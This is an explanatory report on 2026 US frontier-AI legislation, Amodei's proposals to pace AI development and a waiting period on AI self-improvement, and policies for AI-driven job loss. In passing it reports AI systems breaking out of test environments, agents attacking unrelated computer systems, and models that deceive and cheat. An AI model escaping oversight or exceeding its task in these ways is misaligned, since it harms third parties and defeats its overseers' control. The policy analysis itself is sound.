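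Bullock considered the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it overrode so many state laws. The draft could have overridden all three state laws on frontier developers, but it would have left in place laws of general application and many rules on AI products such as companion chatbots. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* reported that many observers thought the draft unlikely to pass the House, given opposition from parts of the industry and various members of Congress.

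### The FRONTIER Act of July

On 23 July, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the frontier part of the draft as a separate bill, H.R. 9925. The forum post *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* points out that seven weeks from discussion draft to introduced bill is fast for Congress. That speed is some evidence against Amodei's picture of a slow legislature, although introducing a bill is easier than passing one.

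The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers:

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | A report with each new model; incident reports |
| Large frontier developer | Also has over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | A published safety framework and a yearly audit of whether the company follows it |
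| Very large frontier developer | Also has over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Continuous assessment by a licensed verifier, with a report at least every six months |

Under the bill, a company must meet both financial tests to enter a tier. A research lab that had spent $20 billion over three years but sold nothing would not be subject to the yearly audit or the licensed verifier, whereas Anthropic's framework would cover it on spending alone. The bill counts reinforcement learning and other later training towards its computing power threshold, while the framework is less clear on this point.

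The bill would also let an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise its thresholds by regulation, but not lower them. If training requires less computation in the future, as Anthropic predicts, dangerous models could be trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and Congress would need to pass another law to cover them.

The bill is stricter than the framework on incidents. Developers would have 72 hours to report one, or 24 hours if it posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, rather than the framework's 15 days. Losing control of a model would count as an incident even if nobody was hurt. An incident of this kind was in the news when the sponsors introduced the bill. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, co-sponsor Erin Houchin referred to an advanced AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week.

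The FRONTIER Act would also fix a serious weakness in Anthropic's plan. Under the plan's strictest safeguards, a careless evaluator could prevent the Agency from acting. The Act would let the Under Secretary order an extra assessment at any time, including one to check an earlier verifier's findings. Verifiers would lose their licence if models they had approved turned out to be inadequately controlled, unless they had warned the developer and recommended an adequate remedy.

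The bill would also protect licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. A victim would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. This protection might encourage more organisations to become verifiers, which the market needs, but it would remove one reason for them to be careful.

Verifiers would accept a developer's precautions if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is. This standard is sensible in principle, but it requires a verifier to put a value on future medical discoveries and a probability on a pandemic, so two honest verifiers could easily reach opposite conclusions.

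Fines for ignoring these duties could reach $1 million per violation per day, less than 1% of Anthropic's daily revenue in May.

### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

The bill's main power to stop a model belongs to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend its release, its use inside the company or even its development. To do so, the Secretary would first have to find an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as one that is "present or impending". But the bill's definition of catastrophic risk, like California's, requires only that the risk be foreseeable and material, so a model that already gave users dangerous help might qualify before anyone had planned an attack.

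An emergency order would go through these stages:

1. The Secretary issues a provisional order. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent.
2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request and has to show adequate evidence for the order.
3. The provisional order ends after 45 days at most, unless the Secretary replaces it with a final order.
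4. A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it repeatedly but must make a new finding each time.
5. The developer can challenge a final order in a federal court in Washington, which can overturn it if it is arbitrary or unlawful.

Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and people who did so deliberately could go to prison for up to ten years.

Federal officials, "including the President", could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only by using emergency orders. A developer could sue over any other federal action taken because of such a risk. These provisions do more to stop the government from bypassing the new rules than anything in Anthropic's framework.

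The bill might still not have prevented what happened to Fable 5. The Secretary could have issued a provisional order without a technical assessment and, by citing urgency, without warning. The order could have lasted 45 days, more than twice as long as the models were offline. During that time, Anthropic could have challenged it in court only on constitutional grounds. The government would have had to give the company its preliminary reasons and notify Congress within three days. That would have been an improvement, but the bill requires the government to publish only final orders.

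Officials could also avoid the restriction by giving a different reason for acting. The restriction applies only when they act wholly or substantially because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department, for example, could say it wanted to keep advanced technology from foreign competitors and argue that its export powers were unaffected. A court might examine whether the stated reason was the real one, but that would take time.

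The bill offers only partial protection against political favouritism. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary, who leads the technical work, but can act without their agreement. The president chooses and can dismiss the Secretary, so a determined White House could still use a restriction to target a company it disliked. It would need a written justification to keep the restriction beyond 45 days, and a judge could then examine it.

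In return for these federal powers, the July bill would stop states from imposing their own requirements on developers for disclosure, outside audits and incident reports about catastrophic risk. The June draft had limited this override to three years, but the July bill set no expiry date. State attorneys general could, however, request developers' reports and sue under the federal rules.

### The bills of late 2026

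By December, overriding state laws had lost political favor. In *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), Hashim, Irwin and Ford compare three proposals, none of which would override stronger state laws, and call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. One is a revised FRONTIER Act from Trahan. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor, though Trahan says she and Obernolte are still talking.

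The other two proposals are newer. Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, and Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy published an outline of the SAFE AI Act in November, followed by a discussion draft. All three proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Who is tested | Who tests | Power to block | State law |
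|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's June framework | Developers above 10²⁵ FLOP with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending | Independent evaluators, perhaps with a government body later | Options ranging from fines to an order taking a model off the market | Overridden only by an equally strong federal regime |
| Great American AI Act draft (June) | Developers of the most powerful models | Independent verifiers | Attorneys general can go to court | Overridden for three years on model development |
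| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Very large frontier developers | Licensed independent verifiers | Emergency order by the Secretary of Commerce | Overridden on disclosure, audits and incident reports |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Developers of advanced AI | Independent verifiers | Yes, for dangerous models | Stronger state laws survive |
| MONITOR Act | Developers of advanced AI | Independent verifiers | No release without approval | Stronger state laws survive |
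| SAFE AI Act draft | Frontier developers, before internal or external deployment | Government evaluators inside the companies | The Secretary of Commerce can block a release | Stronger state laws survive |

The MONITOR Act most closely matches Amodei's comparison with the Federal Aviation Administration, because it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues observe that the bill would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. Formal rules would be better than secret ones, but a licensing system requires officials to decide on every covered model, which gives them more chances to favour one company over another.

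In September, Schiff explained his reasons for legislating in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026). He cited warnings from experts and reports of developers losing control of AI agents, and was glad that the biggest AI companies were "clamoring for regulation". He also praised the idea of placing independent monitors inside the companies. The SAFE AI Act draft goes further on this than his own bill, since the draft's inspectors would work for the government.

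Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. It would require models to meet safety standards set by the government and to be tested before a company releases them or uses them internally. Anthropic's framework requires no outside test at either point. The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards.

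*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) gives the sponsors' reasons. Jacobs objected that companies write their own rules while their models break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems. Maloy, the only Republican among the three, said developers should show that they have "done their homework" before a wide release, and wanted to leave room for Utah's own safeguards. Like the sponsors of the other bills, they pointed to incidents and experts' warnings. None of the sponsors credited Amodei's essay in these statements.

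### Where the bills stood on 4 December

None of these proposals had become law by mid-September. Saxena reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) that 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor. The SAFE AI Act was still a draft open to comments, and the MONITOR Act had been introduced a day earlier. Bills expire when a Congress ends, so sponsors will have to reintroduce any that don't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

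Even if Congress passed a bill quickly, testing would not start soon. Under the SAFE AI Act draft, the Secretary of Commerce could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. The July FRONTIER Act had a similar delay. The Commerce Department would have had 180 days to write rules for licensing verifiers, and the largest developers would have had up to a year to comply after the first suitable verifier got a licence. At the recent pace of improvement, METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks AI models can complete, would grow about 32-fold in 18 months.

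## Rules on the pace of AI development

Amodei's June proposals cover how companies test, secure and release AI models, but not how fast they improve them. He expected stricter rules to become necessary, writing that the most powerful systems might "relatively soon" resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials" more than aircraft and threaten humanity as a whole. He did not say what rules would suit such a technology. He warned against acting too early and said lawmakers should regulate the dangers already emerging and prepare to react faster to new ones.

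He held to that advice for about three months. On 12 September he published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which called on AI companies to slow down. In a sequel on 30 November, he proposed a law that could stop a company from training a model at all.

### The September essay

Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. A large group of OpenAI's agents had also attacked computer systems that had nothing to do with their task. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, more capable agents that behaved as badly could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

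Campaigners called for a pause as early as 2023. Amodei thinks this made little sense then, because researchers could learn little about controlling stronger models from the weak models of the time. He compares such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and attack computers, so researchers can study how these behaviours arise and try to prevent them. He believes an extra year or two of this work, before AI becomes critically capable, would greatly reduce the danger. This argument resembles his June defence of having waited to regulate, and it carries the same risk of acting too late.

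His plan had three steps, which governments and companies need not take strictly in order:

1. Embedded evaluators: every frontier company gives a team of outsiders ongoing access similar to an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models.
2. Coordination among democracies: companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast AI may advance.
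3. Global coordination: democratic governments seek agreements with China and other authoritarian states, as far as anyone can verify that those states comply.

Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators immediately and called on governments to require them at other companies. These evaluators would see far more than those in the June framework, who periodically review a company's risk report. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, expects embedded evaluators to have access to internal models, logs and communications channels.

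The heads of OpenAI, xAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft agreed within hours, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia dissented, according to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026). Nearly 1,400 employees of frontier companies signed a statement asking for the tools to pace automated AI development. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reported that President Trump rejected a slowdown because he sees AI as a contest with China. Agreement within the industry was also weaker than it appeared. Three days after the essay, Leicht observed that other companies had hardly engaged with the substance of Amodei's ideas, and that nobody had settled whether "pacing" meant limits on capabilities, on computing power or on something else.

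### Five principles for a law

In Part 2, Amodei outlined five elements of a law for companies at or near the frontier:

- Risk assessment: a company assesses the risks each time it starts training a new frontier model or using one internally, and publicly discloses serious incidents.
- Testing and auditing: a government agency, or an organisation it licenses, tests the models. The government can block a release, an internal deployment or a training run that poses an unacceptable risk.
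- Embedded evaluators: every frontier company must admit them.
- A speed limit on recursive self-improvement: a significantly more capable model may not help to improve future models until a waiting period has passed.
- Pacing the frontier: a company may not train or deploy a model above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match.

Auditors would also stage cyberattacks on the companies to test how well they protect their model weights, according to Deutscher's *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts* (2026).

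The power to stop training is the most far-reaching. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, calls the combination of testing and capability thresholds "something close to a license to train", which would apply even without an imminent danger. The Anthropic draft bill that Politico had published six weeks earlier would have let the government act only against an imminent catastrophe.

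In September Amodei considered two ways of pacing the frontier: capability thresholds, and a cap on the computing power a company may use for research on better models. He now prefers thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, prefers the cap. Lifland thinks disputed judgement calls about blocking models are unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is so immature. A cap needs fewer of them, since it is easier for an inspector to count computers than to decide whether safety has kept up with capability.

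Thresholds also need a measure of capability. Amodei credits OpenAI with proposing perplexity, which usually means a model's uncertainty about the next token. A perplexity of 10 is the uncertainty of choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Companies can calculate it for any language model with little computation. But it is another form of the prediction error in the scaling laws, so it is an equally indirect guide to skill at hacking or biology.

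Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, described a "chilly reception outside Anthropic", but people who worry about AI risk had more mixed reactions. Lifland supported the rules on risk assessment, testing and embedded evaluators. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agreed that states should remain free to pass stricter laws and that obeying a safety law should not protect a company from lawsuits.

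### How a waiting period would work

Amodei treats recursive self-improvement (RSI) as a matter of degree. For years, AI companies have used models to filter training data or make calculations on their chips more efficient. At the other extreme, a model would build its successor, which would build the next, without human intervention or understanding. Amodei calls this "full RSI" and thinks no company should do it. Because the line between ordinary help and full RSI is hard to draw, he would regulate the timing instead.

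The legal wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and an agency could lengthen it substantially. Suppose a company finishes training a much better model on 1 March. It could immediately use the model for other purposes, including selling it if the other rules allowed. Its researchers would keep developing the next model with the help of older ones, and could start using the new model for that work on 30 April after a 60-day wait, or on 30 May after a 90-day wait.

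The cost to the company depends on how much better the new model is at research. Say that research goes r times as fast with the new model as with the old one. In a wait of w days, the company does work that would have taken only w/r days with the new model, so it loses

delay = w − w/r = w × (1 − 1/r)

| Speed of research with the new model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
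| 1.25 times as fast | 3 days | 12 days | 18 days |
| Twice as fast | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 10 times as fast | 13 days | 54 days | 81 days |

The wait therefore causes little delay when progress is gradual, but a delay of nearly its full length when each model is a far better researcher than the last, which is when slowing development matters most. The formula assumes that building the next model takes longer than the wait. If older models could finish building it before the wait ended, the delay would be smaller.

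Lifland used a fuller model of AI progress and applied the wait to every improvement from January 2027. In his model, a wait of 60 to 90 days delayed full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. These are medians of very wide ranges. He calls it generous to assume that the wait covers every improvement, because Amodei's rule covers only models with "significantly greater" capabilities. A company could avoid the rule by improving its models in many small steps, unless the agency compared each model with the last one that had completed a wait.

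The boundary between safety research and capability research would also cause disputes, since a model that helps engineers find errors in a training run makes the next model both safer and more capable. Another problem is that if a company sold its new model during the waiting period, a rival might use it for research on the first day. Amodei's wording seems to forbid this, because it restricts what the model may do and not only what its developer may do. Enforcing that restriction would mean monitoring customers.

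A waiting period also does not forbid full RSI. On day 91, a company could let the model build its successor without supervision. To prevent that, the agency would have to extend the wait or use its power to block training. But even a short wait has some value, because it gives evaluators a chance to discover that a model is deceptive before it influences the next one.

### Anthropic's trial

Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait itself, between a sixth and a quarter as long as the one Amodei wants in law. The wait starts when the company finishes training a model that advances the frontier, though staff may still use the model for safety and security work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) interprets the gap as a sign of pressure from investors and competitors. Amodei replies that the wait may grow, and that even a limited delay prevents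 a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation.

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, says the offer leaves him nearly speechless. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he compares the AI race to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He had read the September essay as a proposal to slow to 50 km/h, but revised this to 85 after the sequel. He supposes that six more generations of Claude might be enough to reach a critical level of capability. Six 14-day waits total 84 days, and by the formula above the real delay would be even shorter.

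Lifland is more favourable and sees value in practising the technique. He estimates that a 14-day wait, kept up throughout the period of rapid progress, would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

Anthropic has postponed pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei calls this "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In Lifland's model, the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Both can be right, because a late product is expensive for Anthropic, but its researchers keep working in the meantime, so their progress slows only a little.

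The delay may improve security more than it slows AI development. Anthropic says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety work, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*.

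Amodei describes these steps as experiments, so Anthropic can end them at any time. A few hours after his essay appeared, OpenAI published its own and disclosed that it had paused training of its most capable models in September. OpenAI also wants limits on capability that rise only as safeguards improve, but Parekh notes that its essay proposes no waiting period, no enforcement and no role for government. Google DeepMind had already attributed a large improvement in its Gemini models to self-improvement. A company that waits alone falls behind rivals that don't, which helps to explain why Anthropic chose 14 days and is a good argument for a law that binds every company.

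### From June to November

| Subject | June | November | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | A report at least every six months | An assessment whenever training or internal use of a new model begins | Stricter |
| Outside testing | Regular reviews by an independent evaluator | Mandatory tests by an agency or a licensed organisation | Stricter |
| Evaluators' access | Unredacted reports, the best models and answers to questions | Ongoing access similar to an employee's | Stricter |
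| Power to block | Deployment | Release, internal deployment and training | Stricter |
| State laws | A strong enough federal law could override them | States free to go further in most areas | Stricter |
| Lawsuits | Following the rules gives no immunity | Following the rules gives no immunity | None |
| Chip exports to China | Tighter controls | Tighter controls | None |
| AI that improves AI | Companies and evaluators assess the risk | A waiting period as well | New |
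| Capability thresholds | None | No training or deployment beyond them without matching safeguards | New |

The November plan would close several gaps in the Advanced AI Framework, including its lack of any remedy against dangerous training. Amodei still wants a "well-defined administrative process" to protect against arbitrary decisions.

In June, Amodei proposed limiting the power to block models to four named risks. That safeguard may have weakened, because Parekh says the new tests would cover biology, cyber, loss of control and national security. The last term could cover almost anything, and the administration used a national security power against Fable 5 in June. Congress would need to define it narrowly to keep the protection against favouritism that Amodei asked for.

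### Competition law and verification

An agreement between rival companies to slow AI development could be illegal. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that restrain trade, and a promise not to improve a product too quickly might well count as one. Good motives are unlikely to excuse such an agreement. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against an engineering society that had banned competitive bidding among its members, and rejected its argument that price competition would endanger public safety.

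Amodei conceded in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Leicht mentioned an argument that the president could use antitrust law to stop the companies from coordinating. The sequel largely avoids this problem, because a company that obeys a statute has not made an agreement with its competitors. Companies may also lobby together for such a statute. But the plan then depends on Congress, which Leicht thought unlikely to act in time, and on a president who opposes slowing down.

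Scott Singer, Leicht's co-author, warns that the science of verification is at an early stage and that it is unclear what is technically possible. This objection is strongest against capability thresholds, because a company and an evaluator can look at the same tests and disagree about whether safeguards are good enough. A waiting period is easier to check, because an embedded evaluator could inspect the company's records of which models its researchers used and when. The evaluator would still have to trust that the records were complete and that the company had no undeclared computers.

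### China

Beijing dismissed the September proposal as "fearmongering". Singer attributes this partly to suspicion that the United States wants to hold back China's economy, and thinks Beijing could change its position once Chinese companies see dangerous behaviour in their own models. The two governments have had some contact. Amodei welcomed White House steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

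He estimates that the American lead over China is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If Lifland's estimate is right, a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the most economically important AI by 3.5 to 5 months, which is a large part of that lead, and most of it if the lead is only 6 months. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei replies that the lead is big enough to allow reasonable precautions and that the United States has other ways to restrain China. Amodei supports three bills on chips for this purpose.

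Lifland doubts that a lead of this size would give enough time. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, longer than any American lead would allow, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States was serious, try to negotiate, and resume slowly only if the talks failed. Amodei rejects a pause as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

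Their disagreement is mainly about how long it will take to learn to control very capable AI. If a year or two is enough, as Amodei hopes, the United States might be able to slow down on its own. If it takes a decade, his five principles would only delay the danger. Nobody can reliably estimate how long it will take, which is a reason to let the agency lengthen the wait, as he proposes, and to start talking to China before anyone knows.

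### Who should set the pace

Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics at George Washington University, objects to Amodei's role more than to his goals. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), written after the September essay, he accepts that Amodei is sincere and that competition makes AI more dangerous. But he argues that Amodei puts his commercial ambitions ahead of his concern, since he was not worried enough to delay selling shares to the public. Karpf thinks the proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company will revise them if they hinder it.

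Karpf's most specific criticism concerns embedded evaluators. Amodei cites bank supervisors as a precedent, but they have influence because the law requires banks to admit them and the government can impose heavy fines. Evaluators whom a company invites in have no such power. Karpf also sees a problem with pay, having seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator who does similar work alongside Anthropic's staff for a fifth of the money will eventually apply for a job there. If Anthropic's investors fund equal salaries for evaluators, the evaluators depend on the people they are supposed to check. Karpf expects the evaluators to resemble bank supervisors less than Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the books of the energy company Enron before it collapsed in 2001.

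He goes too far in saying that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself, because even the September essay asked governments to require embedded evaluators. The sequel addresses more of the criticism by adding an agency that can stop a training run. Some of its rules would also cost Anthropic money. A 90-day wait would most hurt the company whose newest model was best at research, which may well be Anthropic.

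Making rules legally binding does not solve the problem of pay. But banking already uses versions of two remedies from Anthropic's June framework, pooled funding and cooling-off periods. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, one of the main American bank regulators, funds itself through compulsory fees on banks. Federal law also makes senior examiners wait a year before taking a job at a bank they have recently supervised.

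Bank supervision can fail, however. Before Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, Federal Reserve supervisors had identified serious weaknesses there but did not make the bank fix them quickly enough. Access similar to an employee's would help AI evaluators find problems, but someone with the power to stop the company would still have to act on those problems. Karpf is right that neither Amodei nor Anthropic should choose who that is.

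## Policies for workers who lose jobs to AI

In the June essay, Amodei sees "a decent possibility" of large and lasting job losses whatever companies and governments do, and thinks this "may be an intrinsic property of the technology". Earlier machines took over particular skills, so displaced workers could move to tasks the machines could not do. AI copies human thinking in general, so it might also learn the new tasks, perhaps before people finish retraining.

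Economists have two standard reasons to expect jobs to recover. One is the Jevons paradox, in which a product becomes so much cheaper that people buy far more of it. What happens to jobs then depends on which grows faster, demand or productivity:

jobs after ÷ jobs before = growth in demand ÷ growth in output per worker

Suppose AI takes over 90% of a lawyer's tasks, so that each lawyer can handle ten times as many cases. Every lawyer keeps a job if clients bring ten times as many cases, but only three in ten do if clients bring three times as many.

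The other reason is comparative advantage. Even if AI were better than people at everything, computing power would be limited, so companies would use it where AI's lead was greatest and leave other work to people. People would still have jobs, but not necessarily at a wage they could live on.

Amodei replies in a footnote that AI may advance too quickly for either mechanism to keep up. But speed alone might cause only some years of high unemployment, followed by a recovery. For the job losses to last, AI would also have to do most of the new work that a richer economy creates, and do it more cheaply than people. Nobody can yet test whether it will.

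*Anthropic's head of economics just explained* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how Amodei's forecasts have also changed. In May 2025, he said AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. A year later he sounded more hopeful and suggested that people would do the 10% of a job that AI could not, becoming about ten times as productive. In the June essay, he returned to the prospect of lasting job loss.

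### The job market in 2026

US unemployment was 4.3% when the essay appeared, according to *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself* (Huamani, 2026). Six weeks later Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote that he saw no significant effect of AI on the American labour market. Unemployment was 4.2% in June, there was roughly one vacancy for each unemployed person, and the employment rate among people of prime working age was close to its highest in decades.

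In his most relevant test, McCrory found that unemployment had not risen more among workers whose jobs include many tasks that people automate with Claude than among workers whose jobs include few. He thinks this is because AI's abilities are uneven. Every occupation in the Labor Department's database includes tasks that Claude cannot do, and complex work still needs people to direct the AI and catch its mistakes. He did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably over the following year.

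Lichtenberg considers this hard to reconcile with the idea that AI is already a general substitute for labour. It is much weaker evidence against Amodei's forecast, which is about more capable systems. McCrory accepts that the outlook would change if AI began to automate innovation. He also found that companies had become slower to hire young people for jobs highly exposed to AI.

In November, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, whose founders include former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, described this weak hiring in a joint report. According to the report, as summarised in *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), the United States had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than it would have had if such employment had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy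 added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers wrote that the gap came from companies not hiring people rather than from layoffs.

McCrory and the Burning Glass researchers can both be right. A graduate who takes a job in a café instead of an office counts as employed, and one who returns to university usually isn't counted as unemployed. Even if each of the 1.5 million missing jobs had left one person unemployed, the unemployment rate would be only about 0.9 percentage points higher.

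It is less clear that AI caused the shortfall. The researchers also mention higher interest rates and the end of a hiring boom during the pandemic. The timing supports these other explanations, because in April 2023 ChatGPT was five months old and few companies had reorganised their work around AI. Job advertisements provide better evidence that AI played a part. In industries that use AI widely, the share of entry-level postings was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, but it barely changed in the economy as a whole.

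The unemployment rate for recent graduates reached 5.6% in early 2026, 1.6 percentage points higher than three years earlier, according to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford University. But Windfall Trust's *The AI labs measure how AI impacts work and suggest solutions* reports that companies that use AI intensively increased both their total and early-career staff by 10% to 12% compared with similar firms. Two Harvard researchers replied that growing companies may spend more on everything, including AI.

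Forecasts of greater disruption now also come from outside AI companies. Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist long sceptical of claims about AI and productivity, told Guggenheim (*AI's Economic Reckoning*, 2026) that AI would probably displace 10% of jobs within a decade, or about 1.6 million jobs a year. American employers already lay off more than 1.5 million people in a typical month, so the economy could absorb losses on this scale if they were spread evenly and displaced workers could find other work. Losses concentrated in a few years or a few occupations would be much harder to absorb.

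### Anthropic's three tiers

The Economic Policy Framework (Anthropic, 2026) matches its proposals to the level of unemployment. Anthropic wants governments to start now on the proposals in the first two rows of this table and to prepare the others in advance.

| Unemployment | Main measures |
|---|---|
| Any level | Better statistics, a government unit to track AI's effects, modern benefit systems |
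| About 5% | Capital accounts, wage insurance, tax credits for keeping staff, training grants, job matching, licensing reform |
| About 10% | Longer unemployment insurance, basic-needs payments, help for the worst-hit industries, rules to slow displacement |
| Above historical peaks | Lasting income support, new taxes, public spending on jobs such as care and teaching |

Anthropic designed these recommendations for AI that exists now or will arrive within about a year. Amodei expects "powerful AI" in a year or two, so the framework may be out of date soon after Congress could pass any of it, as Anthropic admits on its summary page.

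The first set of proposals is about collecting information. Anthropic wants more money for statistical agencies, surveys designed to measure AI use, and a requirement that AI companies, including Anthropic, report how customers use their models and how this affects workers. A small government unit would track AI in each sector of the economy and warn when a policy response was needed. Anthropic already publishes an index of how people use Claude, but Amodei notes that governments have kinds of data the company lacks.

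The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026) is a small step in this direction, although exposure to AI is not the same as losing a job to it. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) also reports that a bipartisan bill in Congress would make companies disclose layoffs related to AI. Such a law would miss most of the Burning Glass shortfall, because not advertising a job doesn't count as a layoff.

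Benefit systems need repair regardless of how AI affects jobs. Longer benefits are of little use to someone who waits three months for the first payment. During the pandemic, many states ran unemployment insurance on old computer systems that could not handle the number of claims. These states took months to set up emergency extensions and paid out billions of dollars in error.

### Help at 5% unemployment

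Anthropic's most prominent proposal for normal times is a capital account for every American. The government has already created investment accounts for children, known as Trump Accounts, and deposits $1,000 for each child born from 2025 to 2028. Anthropic would make the accounts permanent and extend them first to young adults entering work and to people in the occupations most exposed to AI. Holders could withdraw money for retraining or moving house. The accounts could also hold shares in AI companies, which those companies could contribute.

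The accounts would grow slowly. At 5% a year after inflation, $1,000 becomes about $1,630 in ten years and $7,040 in forty. Anthropic concedes that the accounts would not help with job losses in the near future and proposes them now because they need time to grow. Anthropic does not suggest how much the government should deposit, but giving $1,000 to each of roughly 270 million adults would cost about $270 billion.

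Putting AI shares in the accounts makes some sense. If AI makes many workers unnecessary, AI companies will probably be very profitable, so the shares would gain value just when their owners needed money. The proposal would also create millions of new shareholders for companies like Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares when it made the suggestion. The proposal's summary page misleadingly contrasts the index funds in today's accounts with a stake in AI companies, since American index funds already hold Microsoft, Alphabet and Nvidia.

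Retention tax credits would go to companies that adopt AI and move staff into substantially different roles instead of dismissing them. The main difficulty is that the government would also pay for jobs that were never at risk. If a company gets $5,000 for each of 250 people it moves, but would have kept 200 of them anyway, the government spends $1.25 million to save 50 jobs, or $25,000 per job. Anthropic acknowledges that such credits can prop up unproductive firms and attract fraud, as a similar scheme did during the pandemic.

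Licensing reform is cheaper. Anthropic proposes giving federal money to states that recognise each other's licences or shorten the route to qualification. About 24% of American workers hold a licence or certificate, and a nurse or electrician who moves to another state may have to qualify again. The consultancy McKinsey estimates that about 11 million workers in declining occupations may have to change to a new one over the next decade, while roughly 85% of growing jobs require a credential. Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Workforce in motion* that only one in seven of the workers who have to change occupation could do so with little or no retraining.

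Most of these measures do little for a graduate who cannot find a first job. Retention credits protect people who are already employed, and wage insurance is only for people who have earned a wage before. The framework offers monthly payments to new job seekers, but only in the 10% tier. If AI reduces hiring before it causes layoffs, new job seekers would be among the last to get help even though they were affected first.

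### Wage insurance

Wage insurance pays part of the difference when someone loses a job and takes another at lower pay. It encourages people who might otherwise hold out for their old salary to accept a new job sooner. In his essay, Amodei describes a payment that covers the whole difference and mentions no time limit. The framework instead proposes a temporary, capped supplement but doesn't give a rate.

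The table uses the example of a worker whose pay falls from $60,000 to $45,000. Its capped version follows the terms of an earlier American program for people who lost jobs to foreign competition, which paid half the difference between old and new pay, up to a total of $10,000 over two years.

| | Essay: the whole gap | Half the gap, up to $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Supplement in year 1 | $15,000 | $7,500 |
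| Supplement in year 2 | $15,000 | $2,500 |
| Total income in year 1 | $60,000 | $52,500 |
| Total income in year 2 | $60,000 | $47,500 |
| Total income in year 3 | $60,000 | $45,000 |

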